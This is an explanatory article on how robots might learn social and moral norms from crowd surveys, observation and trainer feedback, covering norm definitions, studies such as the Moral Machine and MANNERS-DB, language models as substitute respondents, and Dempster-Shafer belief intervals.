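# Teaching robots moral norms through crowd judgements and interactive feedback

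## What a norm is and how a robot could learn one

Social and moral norms are the rules that members of a community expect each other to follow, from queueing in a shop to not hurting people. Robots that work in hospitals, care homes and households face the same rules as everyone else there. Engineers can write some of these norms into a robot's software. Researchers in psychology, robotics and machine ethics (the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines) have proposed that the robot learn the rest from people, through the judgements of a crowd or lessons given by the people it works with.

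Medical robots already deliver medicines and laboratory samples, as Olson notes in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025). In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) imagine such a robot as a nurse assistant. At the front desk, the supervising nurse asks it to take Ms. Jones' medication to her room. Finding the room is a navigation problem, but most of the other things that can go wrong concern norms. The robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should announce itself when it brings medication and answer if Ms. Jones asks a question. If the medicine is a painkiller, the robot may need the chief physician's permission before picking it up. What is appropriate may also change if a doctor or visitor is at the bedside.

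### Why engineers cannot write down every norm

Malle and Scheutz write in *Learning How to Behave* that it is impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance. One reason is that there are so many. The psychologist Bertram Malle speculates in *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), a Robohub essay for general readers, that people know more norms than words of their native language. Nobody has counted, but the guess is plausible. Norms also depend on context. When Malle's group showed people pictures of various places and asked what one is supposed to do there, most of the common answers fitted only one place. Norms differ in strength too, so a plain list of them would not tell a robot which one to break when two conflict. They also change, which is why Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, count continuous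 updating among the basic properties of the human norm system.

Programming alone yields what Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, call a "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as its designers predicted the sort of situation it meets. That is enough for some machines. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, grants that the designer of a simple system in a limited setting may be able to foresee every option and program a response to each. Malle similarly notes in his essay that a robot for elder care need not know how to behave in a kindergarten. The nurse assistant's job is also narrow, but patients and visitors vary, so a designer who has covered "patient alone" and "doctor present" will sooner or later turn out to have missed a case.

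### The definition and its parts

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that the others follow it too.

Norms differ from preferences because people demand that others follow them. Many coffee drinkers take milk, but they don't insist that others do, so taking milk is only a widespread preference. Queueing to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of everyone in the shop. Norms differ from values because they are tied to a particular context and action. Dignity is a value that bears on many actions in many places, and the norm "announce yourself before you enter a patient's room" is one of many ways to respect a patient's dignity. The definition doesn't require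 punishment, so this norm exists even if nobody on the ward has ever walked in unannounced and nobody has ever had to complain.

In their 2020 paper Malle and colleagues write the definition as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

For one of the norms that govern the delivery to Ms. Jones, the parts could look like this (the two numbers are invented for illustration):

- S, the community: the staff and patients of this hospital.
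- C, the context: entering a patient's room with medication.
- A, the action: announcing oneself.
- D_f, the deontic operator with its force. "Deontic" means having to do with duty. The operator marks the norm as a prescription (one must), a prohibition (one must not) or a permission (one may), and the force f measures how strongly the community demands it. On a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strongest prescription, this norm might stand at +0.8.
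- P, the prevalence: the share of the community that in fact follows the norm, perhaps 0.9.

Classical deontic logic, the formal logic of duties, does not include f; it treats an action as simply obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle tested whether ordinary speakers make finer distinctions. In the last of four online studies with English speakers, he asked people to imagine that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they were joining. Each person ranked eight words for prescriptions or eight for prohibitions, then rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community cares when a teacher uses each word. Malle excluded a few careless responses, which left 190 people, and kept the words that differed clearly in strength in both tasks.

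| Prescription | Mean strength | Prohibition | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

People agreed closely on the order of the words, so a robot can reasonably treat "you're expected to" as weaker than "you're required to". Malle leaves open whether the words are evenly spaced in strength, and whether "unacceptable" is equally strong when applied to very different acts. Converting "expected" into +0.8 is therefore a modelling choice that these ratings do not determine.

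A norm's force and prevalence tend to rise together, since people obey strong demands more often, but neither determines the other. Malle and colleagues point out that demand sometimes stays strong after compliance starts to fall, and that many people can follow a weakly demanded norm because it benefits them. If half the nurses stopped announcing themselves while patients still insisted on it, a robot that only counted nurses would wrongly conclude that the norm had half disappeared.

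What a community demands may differ from what is right. Allen and colleagues expected some philosophers to object that this approach confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. The definition covers both moral norms, such as the one against harming patients, and conventions, such as knocking instead of calling out, which hold only because a community has adopted them. Malle suggests that the two may be ends of a continuum. In his 2015 essay, he says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. This is workable for knocking on doors, but less so where the community is divided or in the wrong. Malle, Bello and Scheutz remark that many past communities died out with poor systems of norms.

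### Four kinds of evidence

A learner has to infer a norm from evidence because it never sees the norm directly. Malle and colleagues sort this evidence into instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and social approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way to teach a robot a norm. "You must always announce yourself before you go in" gives the robot a context, an action and, through "must", a degree of force. But signs that state norms are rare, and spoken instructions may be rarer still. Instructions also leave much out. For example, "be quiet in patients' rooms" does not specify whether the robot should answer Ms. Jones. Even a robot that has been given a rule may not apply it well. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put current vision-language models (AI models that process images as well as text) in control of a simulated household robot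 for 750 scored episodes. Although the simulator supplied the household's rules, the models tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within those rules and within safety constraints.

Behaviour is far more plentiful. After a week of watching nurses, the robot could notice that nearly all of them announce themselves. It would learn much less about prohibitions, such as the one against reading one patient's chart aloud to another, because people who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. Behaviour can also be common simply because people want to do it. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. People queue in much the same way and eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways, so uniformity can suggest a norm, though it doesn't prove there is one.

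The consequences of behaviour help to distinguish norms from desires. Behaviour that disadvantages the person who does it and helps others suggests a norm. For example, a nurse in a hurry who stops at the door to announce herself gives up time for the patient's benefit. Rare behaviour that visibly harms others suggests that someone has broken a prohibition. To use this evidence, the robot would have to work out what the nurse wanted and what she would have gained by walking straight in. Malle, Bello and Scheutz judged in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this.

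Disapproval is highly informative when it occurs. If a visitor barges in and gets a sharp look, an onlooker can infer something about the strength of the norm from how sharp the look is. But someone must break the norm first, and that seldom happens in a well-behaved community, which is where one would want to train a robot. Approval of ordinary compliance is even rarer, since people praise conduct that exceeds a norm and don't congratulate a nurse for leaving a patient's handbag alone.

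In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models struggled to learn a rule from other people's compliance and punishment, the evidence that a robot on a ward could gather without offending anyone. They sometimes corrected themselves after their own sanctions. The models were newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and similar places where everyone was subject to a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. For 200 steps, the newcomer could watch the others and see a red cross appear on anyone who broke the rule. It then had to complete tasks in new situations where the shortest path always broke the rule. The strongest model tested finished the task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. Li and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that a model could not succeed by recalling familiar ones. Many hospital norms are common knowledge, so a robot nurse assistant would start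 with an advantage, and the result bears mainly on norms peculiar to its ward.

### Learning from reward

Many proposals for learning norms use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward. A *state* describes the situation, such as "at the front desk with the medicine in the tray". An *action* takes the robot from one state to another with some probability. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and a *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state. The system searches for the policy that brings the greatest total reward over time, sometimes giving later rewards less weight. Researchers call this set-up of states, actions, probabilities and rewards a Markov decision process. If only speed earns reward, then under the best policy the robot takes the shortest route to Ms. Jones and enters her room without stopping at the door.

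The robot could treat disapproval as negative reward and learn to stop barging in. But it would first have to barge in on people, and Malle and colleagues do not want robots to learn manners by trial and error. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, avoids this by inferring a reward function that would explain what others do. Without additions, it cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community, or norms for one role from norms for another. For example, a system that watched a classroom would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the norms that the students follow.

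Another problem with both techniques is that, in their basic form, they produce a tendency to act without an explicit norm. A robot trained this way cannot explain that it spoke up because people who bring medication should announce themselves. It also cannot recognise that "be quiet" and "announce yourself" conflict, because it holds neither as a norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz cite algorithms that do extract explicit norms from observed behaviour, but conclude that observation alone provides too few examples to learn norms as context-dependent as human ones.

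### From ethical theories to a starting norm base

Their proposed remedy is to give the robot some norms and let it learn others, a general idea that predates their work. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to machine ethics. Wallach describes a top-down system as one whose decisions follow a comprehensive ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule. In a bottom-up system, designers create an environment in which the machine explores, learns and receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. Both approaches have serious weaknesses. The philosophical principles behind top-down systems often recommend incompatible actions or none, and a machine cannot calculate the limitless consequences of an act. Bottom-up learning is slow, and Allen, Wallach and Smit note that even the upbringing of children does not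 reliably produce moral adults. A hybrid uses both approaches, and according to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), the difficulty is combining their features appropriately.

In a 2015 essay, Malle moved the discussion from ethical theories to the moral education of robots. He wrote that children acquire norms in two ways. They detect regularities in what people do and in how people react to deviations, and other people teach them by showing, telling and demanding. He suggested that robots could detect such regularities by watching film and television, with people helping to categorise what happens. People would also teach the robot through demonstration and speech, and the robot would have to store each rule with the context in which someone declared it.

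Four years later, Malle, Bello and Scheutz made the hybrid proposal specific to norms. Researchers would identify the legal, moral and social norms that a robot needs for its role and build them in. The robot would then revise these norms by observing, taking instruction, noticing approval and disapproval, and asking for advice. People would thus supply a set of local norms that the robot can correct, rather than an ethical theory. The 2020 paper calls this set the starting norm base. For the nurse assistant, its sources would include nursing manuals, interviews and surveys. Malle and colleagues presented the design as a first step and had yet to test it in full.

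Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, place existing systems on a continuum from wholly imposed to wholly inferred morality and find too few hybrids between the two. Bottom-up systems, which infer morality, have become more common with language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations of everyday situations.

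### Asking a crowd and learning from teachers

Two methods can supply the human part of such a design. In the first, researchers question a crowd before the robot goes to work. The respondents, who usually never meet the robot, read a description or look at a picture of a patient's room and answer what one should or must not do there. The researchers choose the questions, so they can ask about prohibitions that no one ever breaks in public. They can also estimate how widely a norm is shared, because many people answer. However, the answers depend on how well the description captures the room, and they record what people say is right, which may differ from what they do.

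In the second method, trainers teach the robot while it acts or proposes actions. They may give instructions or evaluative feedback, which rates an action, for example with a score or a word of praise. Malle and colleagues suggest beginning in a text-based game or virtual reality, where the robot's mistakes do no harm. Because trainers respond to particular acts in context, they can catch omissions that no questionnaire anticipated. However, each trainer sees only a small part of what the robot does and represents only one person's view, and some may try to corrupt the robot. The two methods can work together. For example, the robot may start with a general norm, stated by a questionnaire respondent, that visitors should announce themselves. If a nurse then stops it at Ms. Jones' open door and tells it to speak up first, it learns that the norm applies to robots carrying medicine, even when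 the door is open.

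## Asking a crowd what is right

Researchers who collect norms from a crowd must first choose the crowd. Malle and colleagues begin with the community where the robot will work, such as the nurse assistant's hospital, and the role it will have there. In practice, researchers mostly recruit people who are easy to reach, such as students, visitors to a website or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

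The researchers then describe a situation in words, with a picture or with a computer-generated scene. A picture can omit relevant facts; a photograph of Ms. Jones' room, for example, would not show that she is hard of hearing. The description also determines whose behaviour respondents judge. Malle and colleagues showed scenes of people in roles, such as a waitress in a restaurant, so they collected norms for people. *RobotEQ* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge robot behaviour, instead showed each scene from the robot's viewpoint and told respondents to take the robot's perspective.

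The next step is to put a question, and its form limits what the answers can reveal.

| Form of question | Example for Ms. Jones' room | What the answers can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing | What is one not allowed to do here? | Norms that people hold but do not think of |
| Yes or no | Is one supposed to knock here? | Norms that the researchers left off the list |
| Ranking | Rank these four behaviours from best to worst. | Whether even the best is acceptable |
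| Rating | How appropriate is vacuuming here, from 1 to 5? | Whether an appropriate action is required or only permitted |
| Forced choice | Should the robot wake her or leave without giving her the medicine? | Better options that the question excludes |

The researchers must then collect enough answers, weed out careless ones and decide in which cases to ask again.

### What comes to mind and what people recognise

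Malle and colleagues tried the first two forms of question on the same kind of material. For free listing, they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each four of eight pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. People had up to 60 seconds per picture to type actions, with some listing what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book".

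People listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms on average, depending on the scene and the question, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. On average, 77% of respondents gave a scene's most common prescription, but agreement fell quickly, and about a fifth or fewer gave the tenth most common norm of either type. Malle and colleagues also compared the top ten norms across scenes. Of the 80 top prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene's top ten, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 top prohibitions.

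In the second experiment, 100 people saw four scenes and pressed a Yes or No key for 14 actions in each. Seven of the actions were common answers for that scene in the first experiment, and the other seven came from different scenes. Respondents judged either whether the actions were prescribed or whether they were prohibited. For prescriptions, they said yes to 92–93% of the scene's own norms, depending on the wording, and to 48–52% of those from other scenes. For prohibitions, the figures were much closer, at about 80% and 70%. People recognised a scene's own prescriptions in about 1.1 seconds. They took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds to judge prohibitions, and were no faster when the prohibition belonged to the scene.

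Together, the two experiments show that a norm's absence from a free list is weak evidence against it. Most of the norms in the second experiment were ones that only a minority had typed in the first, yet nearly everyone recognised the prescriptions among them. The 87.5% figure measures which prescriptions a scene brings to mind. Those prescriptions may also hold in other scenes, since respondents accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes. Some of that acceptance may reflect a habit of agreeing with whatever one is asked.

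Prohibitions are harder to elicit, partly because there are so many of them. Malle and colleagues point out that a single prescription can tell someone what to do, whereas a prohibition rules out only one of countless possible actions. Few people think of the rule against shouting in a library until somebody shouts. Many prohibitions also hold almost everywhere. People who say that littering is forbidden on the beach would say the same of a boardroom, so they are not necessarily mistaken when they accept a prohibition that was originally given for another setting.

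Still, most people do recognise a prohibition once a researcher thinks to ask about it. A sensible procedure would therefore gather candidate norms through free listing and from sources such as hospital manuals, ask about prohibitions separately, and put the candidates to new respondents as yes-or-no questions. Graded words in the questions, such as "suggested" and "required", could also capture deontic force. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues formally represented experimental answers of this kind in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, so that an algorithm can learn norms from them.

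### A robot that needs the lift

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that involves the public in decisions about robot design, asked about a robot from the start. Its article *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* describes a delivery robot that needs a lift that a person also wants, when the two cannot ride together for safety reasons. *What should a robot do?* (2014), a Robohub article by the initiative's co-founder AJung Moon, describes a pilot study in which eight people answered an online survey.

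The survey had twelve versions of the scenario. The person was carrying nothing, carrying heavy things or using a wheelchair, and was either already in the lift or waiting for it. The robot's mail was either urgent or not. For each version, respondents ranked four behaviours: the robot could yield, do nothing, ask the person to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, and thought it worst to do nothing. When the mail was not urgent, they wanted the robot to yield and thought it worst to refuse. Neither result depended on who the person was or where they stood.

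Moon's team used the rankings to train a learning program for a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. In each of the twelve versions, the program tried out behaviours and received the largest reward for the one respondents ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they ranked least appropriate. The trained robot then identified which version was closest to its situation and carried out the behaviour respondents had ranked highest for that version.

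With twelve situations and four behaviours, a simple table would have worked as well as a learning program. The pilot's contribution was to use survey answers in a working robot. Eight people cannot represent everyone who uses a building's lifts, and they could favour conversation only because the researchers had listed it as an option. Their choice is still interesting because it leaves part of the decision to the person at the lift. The initiative also asked more than 320 people whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. According to Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*, the answer depended on who owned the robot, a detail that a scenario's author could easily leave out.

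### What respondents' reasons add

Rankings do not show why people prefer one behaviour to another. Researchers at the University of British Columbia built N-Reasons, a survey platform where respondents choose Yes, Neutral or No, and then must either write a reason or vote for someone else's. The platform lists the most popular reasons first. Groups have 53 members on average, and a typical respondent sees four to six reasons on a page.

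The robot ethics survey on N-Reasons had 826 participants. One of its nine questions adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the survey's version, an automated train makes the decision. In an earlier study with a human at the switch, 90% of respondents chose to divert the trolley, but only 37% of N-Reasons respondents wanted the automated train to divert.

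The respondents' reasons suggest that their votes don't simply reflect a wish for a machine to follow a stricter rule against killing than a person. Many of the most popular reasons were that the train should just stop, which the dilemma was meant to rule out. In others, respondents blamed the people on the tracks, and they used this to support both Yes and No. When a student in the same group ran the human version on N-Reasons with workers from Mechanical Turk, nobody blamed the victims, but almost half of the respondents again chose a reason that assumed the dilemma could be avoided.

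The comparison is tentative because the surveys reached different people and asked different questions around the dilemma. Respondents could also see earlier reasons, so their answers were not independent, and small groups sometimes repeated a single reason. Still, the difference is large enough that a designer should not assume that norms collected for people, like those in Malle's experiments, apply unchanged to robots.

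The researchers meant N-Reasons to advise people who make decisions about robots, and no robot acted on the answers. Anyone compiling norms for a robot could use the method to find respondents who misunderstood the question. For example, respondents who justify a No by saying that the train should have stopped have answered a different question, and counting their votes as support for a norm would be a mistake.

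### The Moral Machine

By far the largest collection of judgements about machines comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in 2016. It presents accidents in which a self-driving car, typically with failed brakes, must harm someone. In one case, the car can either hit a barrier and harm its passenger or drive on and harm several pedestrians. Visitors choose between two outcomes in each of 13 dilemmas per session. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, which some of those researchers wrote, explains that the dilemmas varied nine attributes, including the number and age of the people and whether they were crossing legally. With 20 kinds of character, this gave more than 26 million possible dilemmas. Millions of visitors from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions.

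Most visitors chose to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters, which the team called Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents in countries with a strong rule of law were more willing to protect pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not. The answers were not programmed into any car, and the team argues that they should inform policymakers but that engineers should not code them directly into vehicles. For example, most visitors favoured the young, but a German expert commission had rejected any discrimination by age. Whether a majority should overrule such experts is a separate question.

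Critics object that the Moral Machine's dilemmas are extremely improbable, and that a car in a real accident has more than two options and cannot be certain what each would lead to. The site did not let visitors choose to drive slowly and stop. The objection is stronger for robots in hospitals and offices, which can usually wait, ask or fetch someone. Respondents in the lift study preferred a conversation, an option the Moral Machine's format would have excluded. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* argues more generally that working out what a robot should do is an ongoing project, not a technical puzzle.

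The Moral Machine's team replies that it deliberately removed the easy ways out because simple scenarios isolate the effect of each attribute. It adds that ordinary driving involves the same trade-offs in a milder form. A car travelling between a lorry and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other depending on how much room it gives each. Suppose two programs would each cut traffic deaths in some population from 100 to 20. The first would leave 15 passengers and 5 cyclists dead, and the second 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Someone has to choose between them, even if no car ever faces a dilemma like those on the website.

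This reply justifies using the dilemmas to measure whose safety people put first. But the team itself calls them only a starting point for the statistical version of the problem, and they are even less informative about everyday conduct. Knowing whom people would spare in a crash does not help the nurse assistant decide whether to knock. The sample, though large, is also unrepresentative, because the respondents all had internet access and were curious enough about driverless cars to visit the site. The dilemma format is nevertheless now used for social robots too. Cal State Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, for example, is a website that collects opinions on dilemmas as data for machine learning.

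### Rating ordinary actions

For everyday behaviour, researchers have mostly used ratings. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) generated 1,000 images of a living room with a robot in it. They varied the number and positions of adults, children and animals, whether music was playing, and which way everyone faced. On an online crowdsourcing platform, 15 English speakers per scene rated how appropriate 16 robot actions would be, such as vacuuming, mopping, serving drinks and starting a conversation, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). The 16 count most actions twice, once within a circle around the robot and once along an arrow. Respondents also had to explain their ratings, and the form asked whether a child or animal was in the picture to catch careless respondents.

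The resulting dataset is called MANNERS-DB. Respondents objected to the robot vacuuming or carrying large objects close to people, but they found it more appropriate for the robot to start a conversation nearby, especially if it was facing the group. Tjomsland and colleagues trained a neural network on the ratings. It received 29 numbers describing the scene and predicted a score for each action, along with an estimate of its uncertainty. Its typical error was about 0.48 points on the five-point scale. The network never controlled a robot, and its description of the scene came directly from the simulator. In a real living room, the robot would have to work out who was present and where they were facing.

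MannersDB+, an extension of the dataset, covers three kinds of robot and keeps a record of which respondent gave which rating. This allowed Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, to test whether disagreement follows a pattern. They took 9,238 sets of ratings from 444 people and treated them as an online shop treats customer reviews. Their system learns a profile for each respondent, scene and action, and combines them roughly as follows:

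predicted score = match between respondent, scene and action + respondent's generosity + scene's usual score + overall average

They compared this with networks that were given information about the scene but not the respondent. Adding information about the respondent raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from about 0.3 to between 0.53 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Some of the gain may come from learning who gives high ratings. Even so, much of the disagreement is predictable, so it cannot be mere carelessness, and researchers lose this information if they store only the average. The method needs some earlier ratings from the person, so it would not help with a visitor the robot has never met.

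More datasets appeared in 2026. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, combined the living room scenes with images of five office spaces, because a crowded living room may mean a party, where serving food is appropriate, while a crowded office may mean a meeting that serving food would disrupt. *InterSocialBench* (2026) tests predictions of how people want a companion robot to behave. It records each respondent's preferred action and which of the other candidates they approve or disapprove of, so it shows whether a second choice would still be acceptable, which rankings do not. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) covers personalised judgements of helpful robot services. It excludes violent and discriminatory content, and warns that a good score is not evidence that a system is ready for use among people.

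### When to ask again

A working robot will meet scenes that its dataset doesn't cover, so its designers need a rule for when to consult people. *RobotEQ* used a simple rule while compiling its dataset. Three students labelled each proposed behaviour, and if all three gave different labels, more students judged it until one label had a majority. Malle and colleagues suggest that when a working robot has to weigh norms against each other and the deontic force falls below a threshold such as 0.5, it should ask a supervisor before breaking one of them.

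It would also be useful for a robot to know in advance where people will disagree, so that it could ask in those cases, but programs cannot yet predict this reliably. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) divided the scenes in MANNERS-DB and MannersDB+ into those with similar ratings and those with varied ratings, and trained several programs to tell them apart. The best programs were right 64% of the time on the first dataset and 56% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. People who tried the same task on a sample of scenes did no better than chance, scoring 50% and 45%. Three ratings per scene, the average in MannersDB+, are too few to measure disagreement well, which may partly explain the low scores.

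The designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini avoided the problem by building a device that asks every time. Their electric fan, described in *Ethical Things* (Filip, 2015), posts each dilemma to a site for paid online work, waits for a worker's reply and acts on it. The owner can set the worker's religion, education, sex and age. Vice's *A Fat Man and a Skinny Man Are in a Room* reproduces one question, in which a fat person who sweats a lot shares a room with a thin person who does not. The worker must choose whether the fan should cool the first, the second or both equally, and give a one-sentence reason. Some workers chose the thin person because they disliked fat people. A worker from Bangladesh wanted equal shares because both people would feel hot.

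The fan is a design project meant to provoke discussion, but it shows two limits of live querying, delay and cost. Protein's *Ethical Things* notes that the method would not suit devices that need an immediate decision, and Ms. Jones should not have to wait for her painkiller while a stranger reads about her. *RobotEQ 3.0* paid respondents about ¥150 an hour, or ¥2.50 for a one-minute answer. MANNERS-DB collected 15 answers per scene, which would cost ¥37.50 at that rate, so a robot that asked 100 questions a day would spend ¥3,750 daily. The fan is cheaper because it pays a single worker, but then one person's dislike of fat people can determine the answer. Lower pay would also save money, but it may be unethical. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* examines what follows for survey research if typical pay on Mechanical Turk is morally unacceptable.

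Privacy is harder to protect with live questions than with invented scenes. The fan has to describe the bodies of the people in the room to a stranger, and a nurse assistant might have to reveal a diagnosis. Withholding such details would make the answers less useful. The respondents also have nothing at stake. This can make them more impartial than the people in the room, but it gives them little reason to think hard, and they never learn what happened because of their answers.

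Asking in advance removes the delay and most of the privacy problem, but it does not give respondents a stake in the outcome or make them representative. The crowds in these studies were mostly online workers, students and volunteers, and the fan's owner can even choose a worker likely to share the owner's views. A hospital could instead ask its own patients and staff, who will be affected by the answers, and leave urgent cases to a supervisor.

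### Language models as substitute respondents

A language model can answer quickly and cheaply, so researchers have tested whether it could replace the crowd. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who judged how appropriate 37 everyday behaviours would be in each of 15 situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation received about 40 ratings. AI models predicted what people find appropriate more accurately than individual humans did.

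Results for robots have been much weaker. Doğan and colleagues gave five language models written descriptions of the scenes in MannersDB+. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings. Karpinski and colleagues gave images to three small models that process both images and text, and the best reached 0.22, compared with 0.55 for a network they had trained on the ratings.

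These numbers do not prove that language models misunderstand robots. An average of 40 ratings is a steady target, while the ratings in MannersDB+ vary widely from person to person. Even a network that Doğan and colleagues trained on those ratings reached only 0.42 from the scene alone. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026, and the three models that Karpinski and colleagues tested were small even when they came out. In an earlier comparison cited by *InterSocialBench*, Wachowiak and colleagues gave language models questions from studies of human–robot interaction and found that the models' agreement with people also depended on the task.

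A model that predicts the average American answer well could draft a starting norm base for an American hospital and supply candidate prohibitions that respondents would recognise but not think of themselves. It is less suited to questions on which people differ. All five models that Doğan and colleagues tested made larger errors on scenes where the human ratings varied. The average may also be wrong for a particular ward, and a model cannot supply a local convention that nobody has written down.

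For such cases, Doğan and colleagues built GRACE, a system that adjusts the language model's scores using a person's explanation of the scene, for example that a child is standing next to the robot. With GPT-4o's scores, the correlation with human ratings was 0.47 when a similar network corrected the scores without explanations and 0.57 when the correction used explanations. The explanations came from the same people whose ratings the system was predicting, so a robot could achieve this gain only by asking the person in front of it.

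## Turning many answers into a norm the robot can use

To make survey answers usable by a robot, its designers can turn them into explicit norms, each stored with numbers that show how well the answers support it. Alternatively, they can train a model on the answers to predict how the crowd would judge an action the robot is about to take.

If the robot stores an explicit norm only as the percentage of respondents who said yes, it has no record of how much evidence there is. Suppose the hospital asks whether people may talk in its library. The result is 50% whether one of two respondents says yes or 500 of 1,000 do. The robot should ask more people if it has only two answers, but with 1,000 it can already conclude that the community is split, and more answers are unlikely to change that.

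### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a mathematical theory of evidence that distinguishes ignorance from disagreement. It starts with a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. For the library, the answers are "permitted" and "not permitted". Ordinary probability theory would divide a total of 1 between them. Dempster-Shafer theory can also assign part of the total to the pair, "permitted or not permitted", when the evidence favours neither answer. Each portion is called a *mass*.

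The *belief* in an answer is the mass that supports that answer specifically. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in the opposite answer, so it also includes the uncommitted mass. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper ends of the uncertainty interval, [belief, plausibility].

| Evidence about talking in the library | Mass on "permitted" | Mass on "not permitted" | Uncommitted mass | Interval for "permitted" |
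|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| A little, all in favour | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | [0.2, 1] |
| A little, mixed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | [0.2, 0.8] |
| A great deal, evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | [0.5, 0.5] |

A wide interval means the robot has little evidence, while a narrow one near 0.5 means people disagree. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either. Bayesian statistics can also distinguish the two by tracking how probable each possible share of yes answers is, but it needs a prior, an estimate made before seeing any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't need a prior, which is useful when a robot has just arrived on a ward.

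### From answers to intervals

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) attach such an interval to each norm. In one of their examples, "yelling is forbidden in the library" has the interval [0.9, 1], and "talking is forbidden in the library" has [0.3, 0.6]. The interval concerns whether the norm holds, not how strongly it forbids or requires an action. If a community agreed completely on a norm that it cared about only mildly, the interval would still be close to [1, 1].

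The algorithm handles one context and one kind of norm at a time, such as everything that might be permitted in the library. Each source of evidence supplies a yes, a no or nothing for each action. A source can be a respondent, a sign on the wall or a person whose behaviour the robot observes, so that someone who sits reading counts as a yes for reading. Designers can give sources different reliability weights, though in the tests every respondent counted equally. Learning then takes four steps:

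1. Leave all the mass uncommitted, so that every norm starts at [0, 1].
2. Take the next source and work out what its answers imply for each norm.
3. Move both ends of each norm's interval part of the way towards that result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sources remain.

Step 2 uses two formulas. N stands for the possibilities in which the norm holds, and d for those that fit the source's answers:

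Bel(N given d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

Pl(N given d) = Pl(N and d) / [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d without N)]

The formula for belief is cautious, because it sets the least support for the norm against the most that could oppose it. The formula for plausibility does the reverse. Step 3 is a weighted average:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × Bel(N given d)

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × Pl(N given d)

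The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. They determine how much the robot relies on what it has already learned and how much on the new source.

A simplified version makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that each answer is certain evidence, worth 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and that p₁ is 0.9. Both bounds then follow the same rule:

new bound = 0.9 × old bound + 0.1 × answer

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
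|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 |
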